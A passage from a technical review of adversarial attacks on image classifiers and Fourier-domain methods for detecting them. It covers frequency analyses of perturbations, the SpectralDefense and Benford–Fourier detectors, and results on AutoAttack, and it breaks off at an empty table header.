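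Rezaei tested two large residual networks, WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16, on CIFAR-100, which has the same image format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard test suite. APGD-CE and APGD-T refine projected gradient descent, FAB-T searches for a small perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack changes square patches without using gradients. The table gives the AUC for selected layers.

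| Network and layer | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, layer 2 | 0.566 | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.628 |
| WRN-28-10, layer 7 | 0.887 | 0.961 | 0.535 | 0.553 |
| WRN-28-10, layer 28 | 1.000 | 0.430 | 0.311 | 0.277 |
| WRN-70-16, layer 18 | 0.911 | 0.990 | 0.564 | 0.528 |
| WRN-70-16, layer 70 | 1.000 | 0.484 | 0.340 | 0.346 |

The middle layers separated images from the two gradient attacks well from clean images, but hardly separated those from the other two attacks. In the final layer, the score separated APGD-CE images from clean ones perfectly, but most FAB-T and Square images scored lower than clean ones, so a detector that flags high scores would be less likely to flag them than clean images. In an adversarially trained WRN-28-10, the scores of clean and attacked images overlapped strongly at every layer examined.

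At a false positive rate of 2%, 79% of APGD-CE attacks, 46% of APGD-T attacks and 98% of the other two succeeded against WRN-28-10 with the layer-7 detector. With the corresponding detector on WRN-70-16, 14% of APGD-T attacks and 75% of APGD-CE attacks succeeded. Rezaei chose these layers because they separated the APGD attacks best, which probably makes the results for those attacks somewhat optimistic. All four attacks target only the classifier. Since the layer barely responds to the directions that the score measures, an attacker who knows about the detector might easily remove the perturbation along those directions, although residual connections also carry the same activations past the layer.

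Rezaei's final system sends suspicious images to an adversarially trained network instead of rejecting them. With the threshold set so that the WRN-28-10 system matched that network's clean accuracy of 72.6%, APGD-CE's success rate fell from 39% to 27% and APGD-T's from 47% to 18%, but FAB-T's rose from 61% to 75% and Square Attack's from 56% to 75%. An attacker who can choose among the four would therefore do better against the combined system than against the adversarially trained network alone.

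## 2019 onward: are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

The input changes that a network magnifies most depend on its weights, so they have no obvious reason to look alike across networks. Many researchers nevertheless assumed that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise, meaning fine patterns that vary from one pixel to the next. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) called this "natural to believe", since people can hardly see the perturbations. *FeatureLens* (2025), a detector that describes each image by 51 numbers, still includes measures of the image's Fourier spectrum because of this assumption. If the belief held in general, a detector could just measure the energy at high frequencies, and a defender could blur most of the perturbation away.

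Whether a perturbation counts as high-frequency depends partly on whether it is measured on its own or relative to the image. Photographs have far more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. Suppose an image has a Fourier magnitude of 1,000 at one low frequency and 1 at one high frequency, and a perturbation adds 1 to each. The perturbation has a flat spectrum, but it raises the low-frequency magnitude by only 0.1% and doubles the high-frequency one. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) measures changes in magnitude as percentages because of this imbalance. Random noise also has a flat spectrum and would give the same result, so a large percentage change at high frequencies doesn't distinguish an attack from noise.

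*MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that the spectra of adversarial images match those of clean images at low and middle frequencies but diverge at high ones. In common attacks, most of the perturbation's energy is at high frequencies, but its distribution varies by attack.

### Sensitivity to one frequency at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how much a network suffers from each frequency separately. Let $U_{i,j}$ be an image of length one that contains a single wave, with frequency $(i,j)$. They changed each test image $X$ to

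$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $r$ is randomly 1 or −1 and $v$ sets the size of the change. The error rates for all frequencies form a grid that they called a Fourier heat map.

The perturbations used on CIFAR-10 had length $v = 4$, more than twice the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 0.03. A normally trained network made many errors at every frequency except the lowest, and so did an ImageNet network. Both were therefore sensitive to middle as well as high frequencies.

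Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network much more robust at the higher frequencies but less robust at the lowest. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images had a similar effect. The trade-off also appeared with ordinary image damage. Under speckle noise, accuracy rose from 70% to 92% with noise training and to 82% with adversarial training. Under fog, which changes mainly low frequencies, accuracy fell from 90% to 72% with noise training and to 73% with adversarial training. Yin and colleagues suggested that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because most of the information in photographs is at low frequencies.

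Yin and colleagues then ran the PGD attack on every test image, subtracted the clean image from each successful adversarial one, and averaged the Fourier magnitudes of the differences. The perturbations for the normally trained network were spread evenly over all frequencies, so they were "high-frequency" only in comparison with natural images. Those for the adversarially trained network were more concentrated at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

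JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, is a poor defence because the normally trained network is fragile at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who searches the lower ones should easily find errors. Yin and colleagues also warned that the statistics of perturbations depend on how the attacker makes them, and said that overlooking this had led to many false claims about detection.

Training a network on noise that matches a corruption's average spectrum can make it less accurate on that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average Fourier magnitudes as fog. Its accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, although it became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. Average magnitudes don't capture how the waves line up in a particular image, which can affect how the network classifies it.

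### What a convolutional layer does to a wave

The heat maps describe frequencies in the pixels. Yin and colleagues also made maps for hidden layers by measuring how far each input wave moves a layer's activations on average. These maps show which input waves disturb the layer, but not which frequencies then appear in its feature maps.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, worked out the connection for a simplified network whose layers are purely linear, move their filters one position at a time, and treat opposite edges of the image as neighbours. Such a layer can strengthen, weaken or shift each wave, but it cannot change the wave's frequency. For example, a filter that subtracts from each value the value to its left turns the constant row (1, 1, 1, 1) into zeros and the fine ripple (1, −1, 1, −1) into (2, −2, 2, −2). A filter that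 adds the two values doubles the constant row and erases the ripple.

In this simplified network, single waves, each with a suitable mix of colour channels, are the right singular vectors of the whole stack of layers. The most effective small perturbation is therefore a single wave. The learned weights determine its frequency, which the derivation does not require to be high.

Real networks break these assumptions, and each departure separates the frequencies of a feature map from those of the input:

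- A layer with stride 2 evaluates its filter at every second position. Keeping every second value of (1, −1, 1, −1) gives (1, 1), so the finest ripple becomes a constant.
- Setting negative values to zero gives (1, 0, 1, 0), an equal mixture of a constant and the original ripple.
- Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small region. On pairs of neighbours it also gives (1, 1).

Tsuzuku and Sato proved that a stride merges particular sets of frequencies, so a high-frequency perturbation in the pixels can appear as a low-frequency change in a hidden layer. They suspected that max-pooling, which mixes frequencies further, made two of their networks less sensitive to single waves.

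Their experiments showed that the simplified theory still predicts a weakness in real networks. They chose one wave for each combination of network and dataset, added it to every image, and counted how often the predicted label changed. On CIFAR-10, with a maximum change of 10 brightness levels, the wave changed 82% of a Wide ResNet's predicted labels, while random noise changed 8%. On ImageNet, a single wave shared by four networks changed 35% to 50% of predicted labels. The attack needs only the predicted labels, because it searches over just two numbers, the horizontal and vertical frequency.

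On ImageNet, the networks were most sensitive to frequencies in the middle of the spectrum and relatively robust to high ones. Fully connected networks mostly lacked this sensitivity to particular frequencies, which supports the explanation based on convolution. FGSM perturbations concentrated at the frequencies to which each network was sensitive, and these differed between datasets and architectures. Tsuzuku and Sato concluded that the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency is a "common myth".

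### The network's layers leave patterns in the pixels

Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, found more specific differences between architectures. They studied semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, on street scenes from German cities. For each attack, they averaged the Fourier spectra of perturbations over 2,975 images. The spectra had a regular grid for perturbations made for the network ICNet and a box-shaped pattern for those made for FCN. Each pattern stayed largely the same across images and four types of attack.

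ICNet uses interpolation to resize its images or feature maps at six points. When Kapoor and colleagues used more advanced interpolation methods, the grid became weaker. Their explanation is that the attack's gradient passes backwards through the layers, and each layer leaves its own pattern in it. In this case hidden layers influence the pixel spectrum, but the pattern comes from the network the attacker used, so it may change with a different network.

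They exploited the regularity in a defence. A Wiener filter multiplies the coefficient at each frequency by

$$G = \frac{\lvert X\rvert^2}{\lvert X\rvert^2 + \lvert R\rvert^2},$$

where $\lvert X\rvert^2$ is the power of clean images at that frequency and $\lvert R\rvert^2$ the power of known perturbations. If the image has nine times the perturbation's power, the filter keeps 90% of the coefficient. If the two are equal, it keeps half. Averaged over the attacks, the filter improved the overlap between predicted and true regions by about 6 percentage points on ICNet and 3 on FCN, and cost 0.5 points on clean images. In a test against an attacker who knew about the filter, it still did better than the five other methods, such as JPEG compression and median blurring.

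### The training data matter too

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, traced the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency largely to experiments on CIFAR-10. They computed how strongly a network's top class score responds to each frequency of a PGD perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the response was greatest at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted it towards low ones. On ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, the response was greatest at low and middle frequencies even after normal training. The datasets still differed in this way with another architecture, with shrunken ImageNet images and with an $L_2$ attack. The paper's maps use a contrast adjustment that shows which frequencies are stronger but not by how much, so the maps may exaggerate the difference from the even spread that Yin and colleagues saw.

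Changing the data gives more direct evidence. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes a version of CIFAR-10 with its frequencies reversed, so that coarse structure becomes fine structure and vice versa. When a network was trained on these images, the adversarial perturbations also moved to high frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) likewise found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, training method and architecture.

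The sign step in FGSM and the usual form of PGD adds high frequencies to the perturbation, because it turns a smooth wave into a square one with sharp edges. Some of the high-frequency energy in these perturbations is therefore a by-product of the maximum-norm budget.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked which frequencies in an adversarial image cause a model's errors. They removed all frequencies above a cutoff from clean and adversarial images, then raised the cutoff step by step.

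When images contained only their lowest frequencies, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 classified clean and adversarial images about equally well. As the cutoff rose to include higher frequencies, accuracy on adversarial images climbed to about 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. The damage to these networks therefore came from middle and high frequencies. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on adversarial images at low frequencies. Adversarially trained convolutional networks also lost accuracy at low and middle frequencies.

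Maiya and colleagues had objected to filtering experiments of this kind because low frequencies carry much of the information about the label, so an experimenter can't run the opposite test by removing them. Chen and colleagues partly avoided the problem by exchanging frequency bands between a clean image and its adversarial version, which leaves a complete image. The exchange confirmed their results for one normally trained and one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Their results on Tiny-ImageNet are harder to reconcile with those of Maiya and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues again attribute the damage in convolutional networks to middle and high frequencies.

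In magnitude, adversarial images differed from clean ones most visibly at high frequencies, even for the adversarially trained network, where low and middle frequencies made the attack work. A detector might therefore rely on a part of the perturbation that contributes little to the attack. Detection based on low-variance principal components had the same weakness.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) links input frequencies to internal features in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as comparable lists of numbers. As a filter removed the middle and high frequencies from adversarial images, their features changed abruptly. The features of clean images and images with Gaussian noise stayed stable, so not every disturbance produces the effect. But the filter acts on pixels, so the result does not show the frequencies of CLIP's own activations. A perturbation confined to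 low frequencies would also pass through the filter largely intact.

### Attacks confined to one band

Low-frequency perturbations can also fool image classifiers. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to restrict the frequencies in an iterative attack on ImageNet classifiers. One version kept only the lowest 18% of the frequency components. Adversarially trained networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended ones. The winning defence from a 2017 competition, which removes noise before classification, gave no additional protection. However, the perturbations were visible at the competition's limit of 16 brightness levels, and restricting the attack to low frequencies did not make it more effective against undefended networks.

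Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, divided most of the spectrum into eight bands and attacked an ImageNet classifier in each. Its accuracy fell from 73% to between 3% and 7% in seven of the bands, and to 17.5% in the lowest. The attacks may not have stayed entirely within their bands, because the sign step leaks some energy into others. The researchers also trained a network on the lowest band alone. It reached 59% accuracy on clean images but only 0.3% under an attack in that band, so relying on low frequencies does not by itself make a network robust.

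*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar test on vision-language models, in which low-frequency and high-frequency attacks succeeded almost equally often. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and 400 samples, low-frequency PGD succeeded 79% of the time and high-frequency PGD 82%.

### A detector that learned the wrong frequencies

Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, show what happens when a detector is trained on too few kinds of attack. A super-resolution model turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. The attacker alters the model's weights so that its output looks faithful but a separate classifier mislabels it, for example by calling a war plane a trailer truck. This differs from the usual adversarial example because the attacker does not perturb the input image.

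The detector groups the output image's Fourier coefficients into 256 rings by distance from zero frequency, averages the power in each ring, and passes the averages to a classifier built from decision trees. Reid and colleagues tested it on the super-resolution networks SRCNN, EDSR and SwinIR. The table gives the AUC.

| Network under test | Detector trained on the same network | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
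|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 0.926 | 0.564 | 0.934 |
| EDSR | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SwinIR | 0.997 | 0.936 | 0.995 |

The detector trained on EDSR and SwinIR labelled every adversarial SRCNN image as clean. The attack sharply raised the power at the highest frequencies in those two networks, but in SRCNN it lowered the power at most of those frequencies. The detector's AUC was 0.564, so moving the threshold would help little. The Fourier-magnitude detector of Harder and colleagues reached only 0.649 in the same test. Reid and colleagues contrast the high-frequency rise with ordinary Carlini–Wagner attacks, which earlier work, including that of Harder and colleagues, links to the middle frequencies.

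Training on all three networks fixed the failure, but this requires examples from the network the attacker will use. Reid and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains the super-resolution model to avoid the detector.

### Attacks that shape their own spectrum

Attackers also have reasons to control a perturbation's spectrum other than evading detectors. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) adjusts the perturbation in each frequency band according to what people can notice. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) alters photographs to stop others from training deepfake generators on them, and is designed to survive compression. At a JPEG quality of 50, compression preserves only 56.5% of high-frequency energy but at least 95% of low-frequency energy, so the method favours low and middle bands. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes an image's compressed representation in an image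 generator. The generator's decoder turns these changes into smooth patterns with a spectrum tightly concentrated near zero frequency.

Other attacks give the perturbation a spectrum similar to the image's. *SurFree* (2020) draws random DCT coefficients and scales each according to the size of the image's coefficient at the same frequency, which hides the perturbation among similar detail. In the simplest case, the scaling is proportional, so a 2% perturbation of an image with coefficients of 500, 50 and 5 adds 10, 1 and 0.1. The excess at high frequencies disappears because the percentage change is the same at every frequency.

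Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes a more complete version by Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda, called Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP). IFAP computes a perturbation from the network's gradients, transforms it with the DCT, and reshapes it to fit an envelope derived from the input image's spectrum. Earlier methods applied a fixed mask to selected bands, while IFAP adapts the whole spectrum to each image. Yoshida and Okuda measured the match by the cosine similarity between the spectral profiles of the perturbation and the image. The university reports, without giving success rates, that the perturbations fooled a wide range of architectures and withstood JPEG compression and blurring better than those of existing methods.

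IFAP directly undermines detectors that look for unusual frequencies in the pixels. Its effect on detectors that use feature maps is harder to predict, because the envelope constrains only the input and the network's layers can move energy to other frequencies. The perturbation must also change the hidden activations enough to alter the label, so a hidden layer's spectrum may look unusual even when the pixel spectrum looks natural.

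## 2021: detectors built on the Fourier spectrum of feature maps

In 2021, Harder and colleagues introduced SpectralDefense, which computes the Fourier spectrum of a classifier's feature maps and learns to separate clean images from attacked ones. A 2020 detector had also computed Fourier coefficients from hidden activations, but its frequencies were unrelated to positions in an image.

### A precursor: Benford–Fourier coefficients

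Ma, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients*, studied how a layer's activations divide between large and small values. (They are a different team from the Ma and colleagues who proposed local intrinsic dimensionality in 2018.) They assumed that the activations follow a generalised Gaussian distribution, whose density is proportional to

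$$e^{-|\beta x|^{c}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and the shape factor $c$ sets how peaked the distribution is. At $c = 1$ it is the Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak and long tails. At $c = 2$ it is the bell curve, and as $c$ grows it approaches a uniform distribution. They hypothesized that an attack changes the shape factor, which should vary less between classes and datasets than the mean and variance do.

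The shape factor is hard to estimate directly, so the method uses a quantity that depends on it alone. It takes the logarithm of each activation's size and keeps the part after the decimal point, $\log_{10}|x| \bmod 1$. This part determines a number's leading digits, the subject of Benford's law: 0.2, 2 and 20 all give 0.301. The method treats these values as points on a circle. For a layer with $M$ activations, after subtracting their mean, it computes

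$$|\hat a_n| = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-2\pi i n \log_{10}|x_m|}\right|, \qquad n = 1, \dots, 16.$$

Values of 1 and 10 lie at the same point on the circle, so $|\hat a_1| = 1$. Values of 1 and 3.16 lie at opposite points and cancel, so $|\hat a_1| = 0$. Doubling every value rotates all the points together and leaves the magnitude unchanged. Shuffling the values within a feature map also leaves it unchanged, so these coefficients do not measure spatial frequency.

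Under the assumed distribution, the first magnitude is 0.06 for the Laplace shape, 0.17 for the bell curve and 0.34 for the uniform shape. The expected sampling error is about $0.89/\sqrt{M}$, or 0.009 for a layer with 10,000 activations, so the first coefficient can be used to distinguish these shapes. The later coefficients are mostly too small for this. For a bell curve, the third magnitude is already 0.002, below the sampling error of a layer with 100,000 activations. If the later coefficients help the detector, it is probably because real activations depart from the assumed distribution. For example, in a layer that sets negative values to zero, all the zeros become one repeated value after the mean is subtracted. If they make up half the layer, they contribute a term of magnitude 0.5 to every coefficient, which the other activations can reinforce or cancel.

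An SVM receives the 16 magnitudes from every layer. Ma and colleagues trained it on three versions of each image: clean, slightly noisy and attacked. They labelled the noisy versions harmless, as in the work on local intrinsic dimensionality. On CIFAR-10 the AUC was 0.996 against both BIM and Carlini–Wagner, 0.994 against PGD and 0.969 against DeepFool. In tests on unfamiliar attacks, the lowest AUC was 0.878, for a detector trained on BIM examples and tested on DeepFool. On 365 new photographs collected through Baidu and Facebook, the AUCs were at least 0.990.

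The results for BIM and PGD look better than they are because these attacks had a budget of 0.3, about ten times the usual size for colour images. This does not affect the results for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The comparison with older detectors also favours the new detector, because Ma and colleagues withheld the classifier's 50,000 training images from the Mahalanobis method on grounds of fairness. That method scored 66.7% on CIFAR-10 for all four attacks, the same as a detector that never flags anything, because two thirds of the test images were harmless. All four attacks targeted the classifier and not the detector.

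### SpectralDefense, step by step

SpectralDefense keeps the spatial arrangement that the Benford–Fourier method discards. To build the feature-map version, a defender follows these steps:

1. Choose some layers of the trained classifier.
2. Run an image through the classifier and collect every feature map in those layers.
3. Apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform to each feature map separately.
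4. Keep either the magnitude or the phase of every coefficient.
5. Join the results into one long list $f_1, \dots, f_d$.
6. Repeat for many clean images and their attacked versions, and fit a logistic regression to tell them apart.

The logistic regression gives each number a weight and converts the weighted sum into an estimated probability that the image is adversarial:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 f_1 + \dots + w_d f_d)}}.$$

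A simpler version does not use the classifier and transforms the three colour channels of the image itself. For CIFAR-10, this gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 magnitudes per image. The paper prints 3,027, but the sizes it gives elsewhere confirm 3,072. Only 1,542 of the magnitudes are distinct, because the Fourier coefficients of real numbers come in mirrored pairs of equal magnitude.

For these detectors, discarding the phase (or the magnitude) matters more than the Fourier transform itself. The transform is linear and reversible, so a logistic regression on the real and imaginary parts could learn only the rules it could already learn from the pixels. A regression on the magnitudes can learn new ones. Suppose a coefficient is near 0 in clean images, and an attack adds 1 to it in half of them and subtracts 1 in the rest. The average coefficient stays near 0, but its magnitude rises to about 1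 in every attacked image.

Harder and colleagues attacked two VGG-16 classifiers, one with 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the other with 72% on CIFAR-100. They kept only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, which left about 8,000 clean–adversarial pairs for CIFAR-10 and 7,000 for CIFAR-100. FGSM, BIM and PGD had a maximum-norm budget of 0.03. Each attack had its own detector, trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, so in the main results the defender knew which attack to expect.

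The feature-map detectors normally use six of VGG-16's activation layers, every second one from the third onwards. At their standard sizes, these layers produce 77,824 values per image, about six times the number of examples used to train the detector on CIFAR-10. A logistic regression with one weight per value can often fit its training data perfectly, so only the results on held-out images are informative.

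### Results on VGG-16

The table gives the AUC on the held-out images.

| Dataset and detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, input magnitudes | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.606 | 0.561 |
| CIFAR-10, feature-map magnitudes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-10, feature-map phases | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
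| CIFAR-100, input magnitudes | 0.984 | 0.941 | 0.951 | 0.622 | 0.546 |
| CIFAR-100, feature-map magnitudes | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.910 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100, feature-map phases | 0.993 | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 0.963 | 0.813 | 0.821 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The pixels alone were enough to detect the three attacks with a fixed budget. They helped little against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, whose perturbations are much smaller, but the feature maps greatly improved detection of these two attacks. On CIFAR-10, the feature maps' phases raised the AUC against Carlini–Wagner from 0.56 to 0.93.

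Phases lost their advantage on CIFAR-100, where magnitudes did better against every attack, so a defender could not have relied on the CIFAR-10 results to choose between them. For DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-100, Harder and colleagues used only the last activation layer and replaced logistic regression with an SVM. The Mahalanobis detector still did better than either Fourier version against those two attacks.

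The phases of the input image were almost useless, with detection rates between 50% and 53%. Reid and colleagues found the same in 2026, with input phases averaging an AUC of 0.50 against their attack on super-resolution models. But Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, detected FGSM images on ImageNet with 93% accuracy from the phases alone. They used a small convolutional network, which can relate neighbouring frequencies and colour channels to each other.

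Small perturbations remained hard to detect even with a stronger classifier. Shah and colleagues combined magnitudes, phases and a map of local randomness, all computed from the pixels. Their detector's accuracy on ImageNet was 98.8% for FGSM and 96.7% for PGD, but 51.8% for DeepFool and 50.7% for Carlini–Wagner. Their signal-to-noise figures for ten sample images imply that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner changed the pixels about a tenth as much as FGSM did. They suggested that larger images make detection harder because these two attacks can spread a small change over more pixels. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 73% for DeepFool and 63% for Carlini–Wagner.

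### Why late layers detect DeepFool

Harder and colleagues also trained detectors on a few consecutive layers at a time. Layer 0 in the table is the input image, and the numbering includes normalisation and pooling layers.

| Layers | DeepFool, magnitudes | DeepFool, phases | BIM, magnitudes | BIM, phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.621 | 0.522 | 0.975 | 0.606 |
| 10–14 | 0.670 | 0.608 | 0.995 | 0.957 |
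| 20–24 | 0.748 | 0.688 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| 30–34 | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 40–45 | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.993 | 0.990 |

BIM was easy to detect even in the early layers. DeepFool became easy to detect only deeper in the network, where the AUC for magnitudes rose from 0.62 to 0.95. The last layers alone did much better than the combined detector, which scored 0.803 with magnitudes from six layers. The tens of thousands of uninformative numbers from earlier layers probably made the useful ones harder to learn from.

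The signal in these late layers probably has little to do with spatial frequency. From layer 35 onwards, VGG-16's feature maps for these images are 2 × 2 grids or single numbers. As in the earlier 2 × 2 example, the coefficients of such a grid are real numbers, so each phase can only be 0 or 180 degrees. One of these phases, for example, shows whether the left half of the grid is more active than the right. A detector that uses the phases of 512 such grids therefore relies mostly on which features are active and roughly where. A logistic regression on the raw activations of the same layers would show how much the transform adds, but Harder and colleagues did not report one.

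A detector that uses the late layers could also get a high AUC by recognising near-ties between classes rather than tampering. DeepFool and the version of Carlini–Wagner used here barely push an image into the wrong class, whereas the network usually has a clear margin on clean images it classifies correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had exposed this weakness in the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality by making the attack more confident. Harder and colleagues left open whether their own detector would withstand attacks designed against it.

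### Which frequencies carry the signal

Harder and colleagues split the input spectrum into four bands, spanning 0 to 32, to locate the signal. On BIM images, the two inner bands gave AUCs of 0.980 and 0.985, and the outer two gave 0.538 and 0.590. The pattern for DeepFool was similar but much weaker, with 0.609 and 0.626 for the inner bands and 0.503 and 0.507 for the outer ones. They concluded that adversarial perturbations are concentrated in the middle frequencies.

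This conclusion depends on how they numbered the frequencies, which the paper doesn't specify. For a grid 32 values wide, standard software puts the constant term at position 0 and the highest frequency at position 16, and the frequencies then decrease from position 17 to 31. If the bands follow this order, the outer two both contain low frequencies and the inner two both contain high ones. Each pair would then hold nearly the same magnitudes, and the results do come in two closely matched pairs. The "middle" bands may therefore be the highest frequencies. That would fit the attacked images plotted by Harder and colleagues, where FGSM, BIM and PGD visibly changed the high-frequency corners of the spectrum.

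Neither reading would hold for every classifier, because Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a perturbation's spectrum closely follows the frequencies the attacked network is most sensitive to.

### Detecting an attack absent from training

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so Harder and colleagues trained detectors on one attack and tested them on another. On CIFAR-10, they did this within two groups of attacks, with FGSM, BIM and PGD in the first and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner in the second. In the first group, every Fourier detector had an AUC of at least 0.877. The Mahalanobis detector did well on some pairs of training and test attacks but failed badly on others, with an AUC of 0.200 when trained on BIM and tested on FGSM.

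In the second group, the feature-map phases transferred well, with AUCs of 0.901 and 0.909, but the magnitudes did not. The magnitude detector reached an AUC of 0.769 when trained on DeepFool and tested on Carlini–Wagner, but only 0.331 when trained on Carlini–Wagner and tested on DeepFool, which means it usually gave DeepFool images lower scores than clean ones. Reversing its decisions would have raised the AUC to 0.669, but a defender would have no way of knowing to do so. The result is surprising because both attacks search for small $L_2$ perturbations that fool the same network. The magnitude detector seems to have learned details of one attack's procedure rather than a property the two attacks share.

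Harder and colleagues did not report testing transfer between the two groups, so their results do not show whether a detector trained on the easily detected attacks is useful against the others.

### AutoAttack: 100% detection at the standard budget

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) tested the approach on AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that researchers commonly use to compare robust classifiers. The team attacked large residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, kept only the Fourier magnitudes, and used either logistic regression or a random forest, which averages many decision trees, as the detector. At the standard perturbation budget of 8/255, the feature-map detector caught 100% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 98.7% on ImageNet. The best adversarially trained classifier at the time correctly classified about 67% of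 attacked CIFAR-10 images.

These detection figures leave out false alarms, but the paper's F1 scores make it possible to estimate them. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. If a test set contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images, $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{1 + t + f}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{2t}{F_1} - 1 - t.$$

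For CIFAR-10, $t = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.990$ give a false positive rate of 2%. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives 5%. The detector that used only pixels detected 99.3% of the ImageNet attacks, but its $F_1$ of 0.871 implies it also flagged about 29% of the clean images.

The table shows the feature-map detector's results at smaller perturbation budgets, with false positive rates calculated in the same way. "Success" is the share of images on which AutoAttack fooled the undefended network.

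| Budget | CIFAR-10: success | Attacks caught | False positives | ImageNet: success | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 98.7% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 95% | 2% | 100% | 97% | 10% |
| 2/255 | 93% | 95% | 26% | 100% | 83% | 19% |
| 1/255 | 50% | 63% | 38% | 99.9% | 69% | 35% |

On CIFAR-10, a perturbation budget small enough to evade the detector also makes the attack fail half the time. Attackers on ImageNet face hardly any such trade-off. AutoAttack still fooled the network on almost every image at 1/255 and on 97% at 0.5/255. At that smallest budget, the detector caught 59% of the attacks and flagged about 41% of clean images, which is not much better than guessing.

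AutoAttack was also a less varied test of the detector than its name suggests. In standard mode, it runs four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images on which the earlier attacks failed. Against an undefended network, the first attack, a form of projected gradient descent, probably succeeds on nearly all images. When Lorenz and colleagues ran the four attacks separately on every image, the feature-map detector's F1 for this first attack was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on ImageNet. For FAB, which looks for a small perturbation, it was 0.55 and 0.52. Guessing would score about 0.50. Rezaei's detector later had the same difficulty with FAB.

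The most useful layers also differed from those in VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, single-layer detectors had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.96 for the first attack when they used early layers, but only 0.68 to 0.78 with nearly all later layers. VGG-16 showed no such decline for BIM, a similar attack. A rule for choosing layers in one network may therefore fail in another.

### Is a budget of 8/255 too easy to detect?

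The same research group then used the result to criticize AutoAttack. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argued that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large. They reasoned that if a simple detector can catch nearly every attack, one can learn little about practical security from a ranking of classifiers by their resistance to such attacks. They also argued that results on CIFAR-10 do not carry over to larger images, on which they found AutoAttack easier to detect. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, a detector given only the pixels missed 11% of the attacks. It missed 4% at 64 × 64 and less than 1% at 128 × 128.

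Their appendix compares the pixel spectrum with the spectrum of the feature maps at several perturbation budgets. The table gives the share of AutoAttack images that each detector missed. The detectors used random forests, and the images were 32 × 32 pixels. CelebA-HQ is a collection of celebrity portraits, which the network classified by hair colour.

| Budget | CIFAR-10: pixels, feature maps | ImageNet: pixels, feature maps | CelebA-HQ: pixels, feature maps |
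|---|---|---|---|
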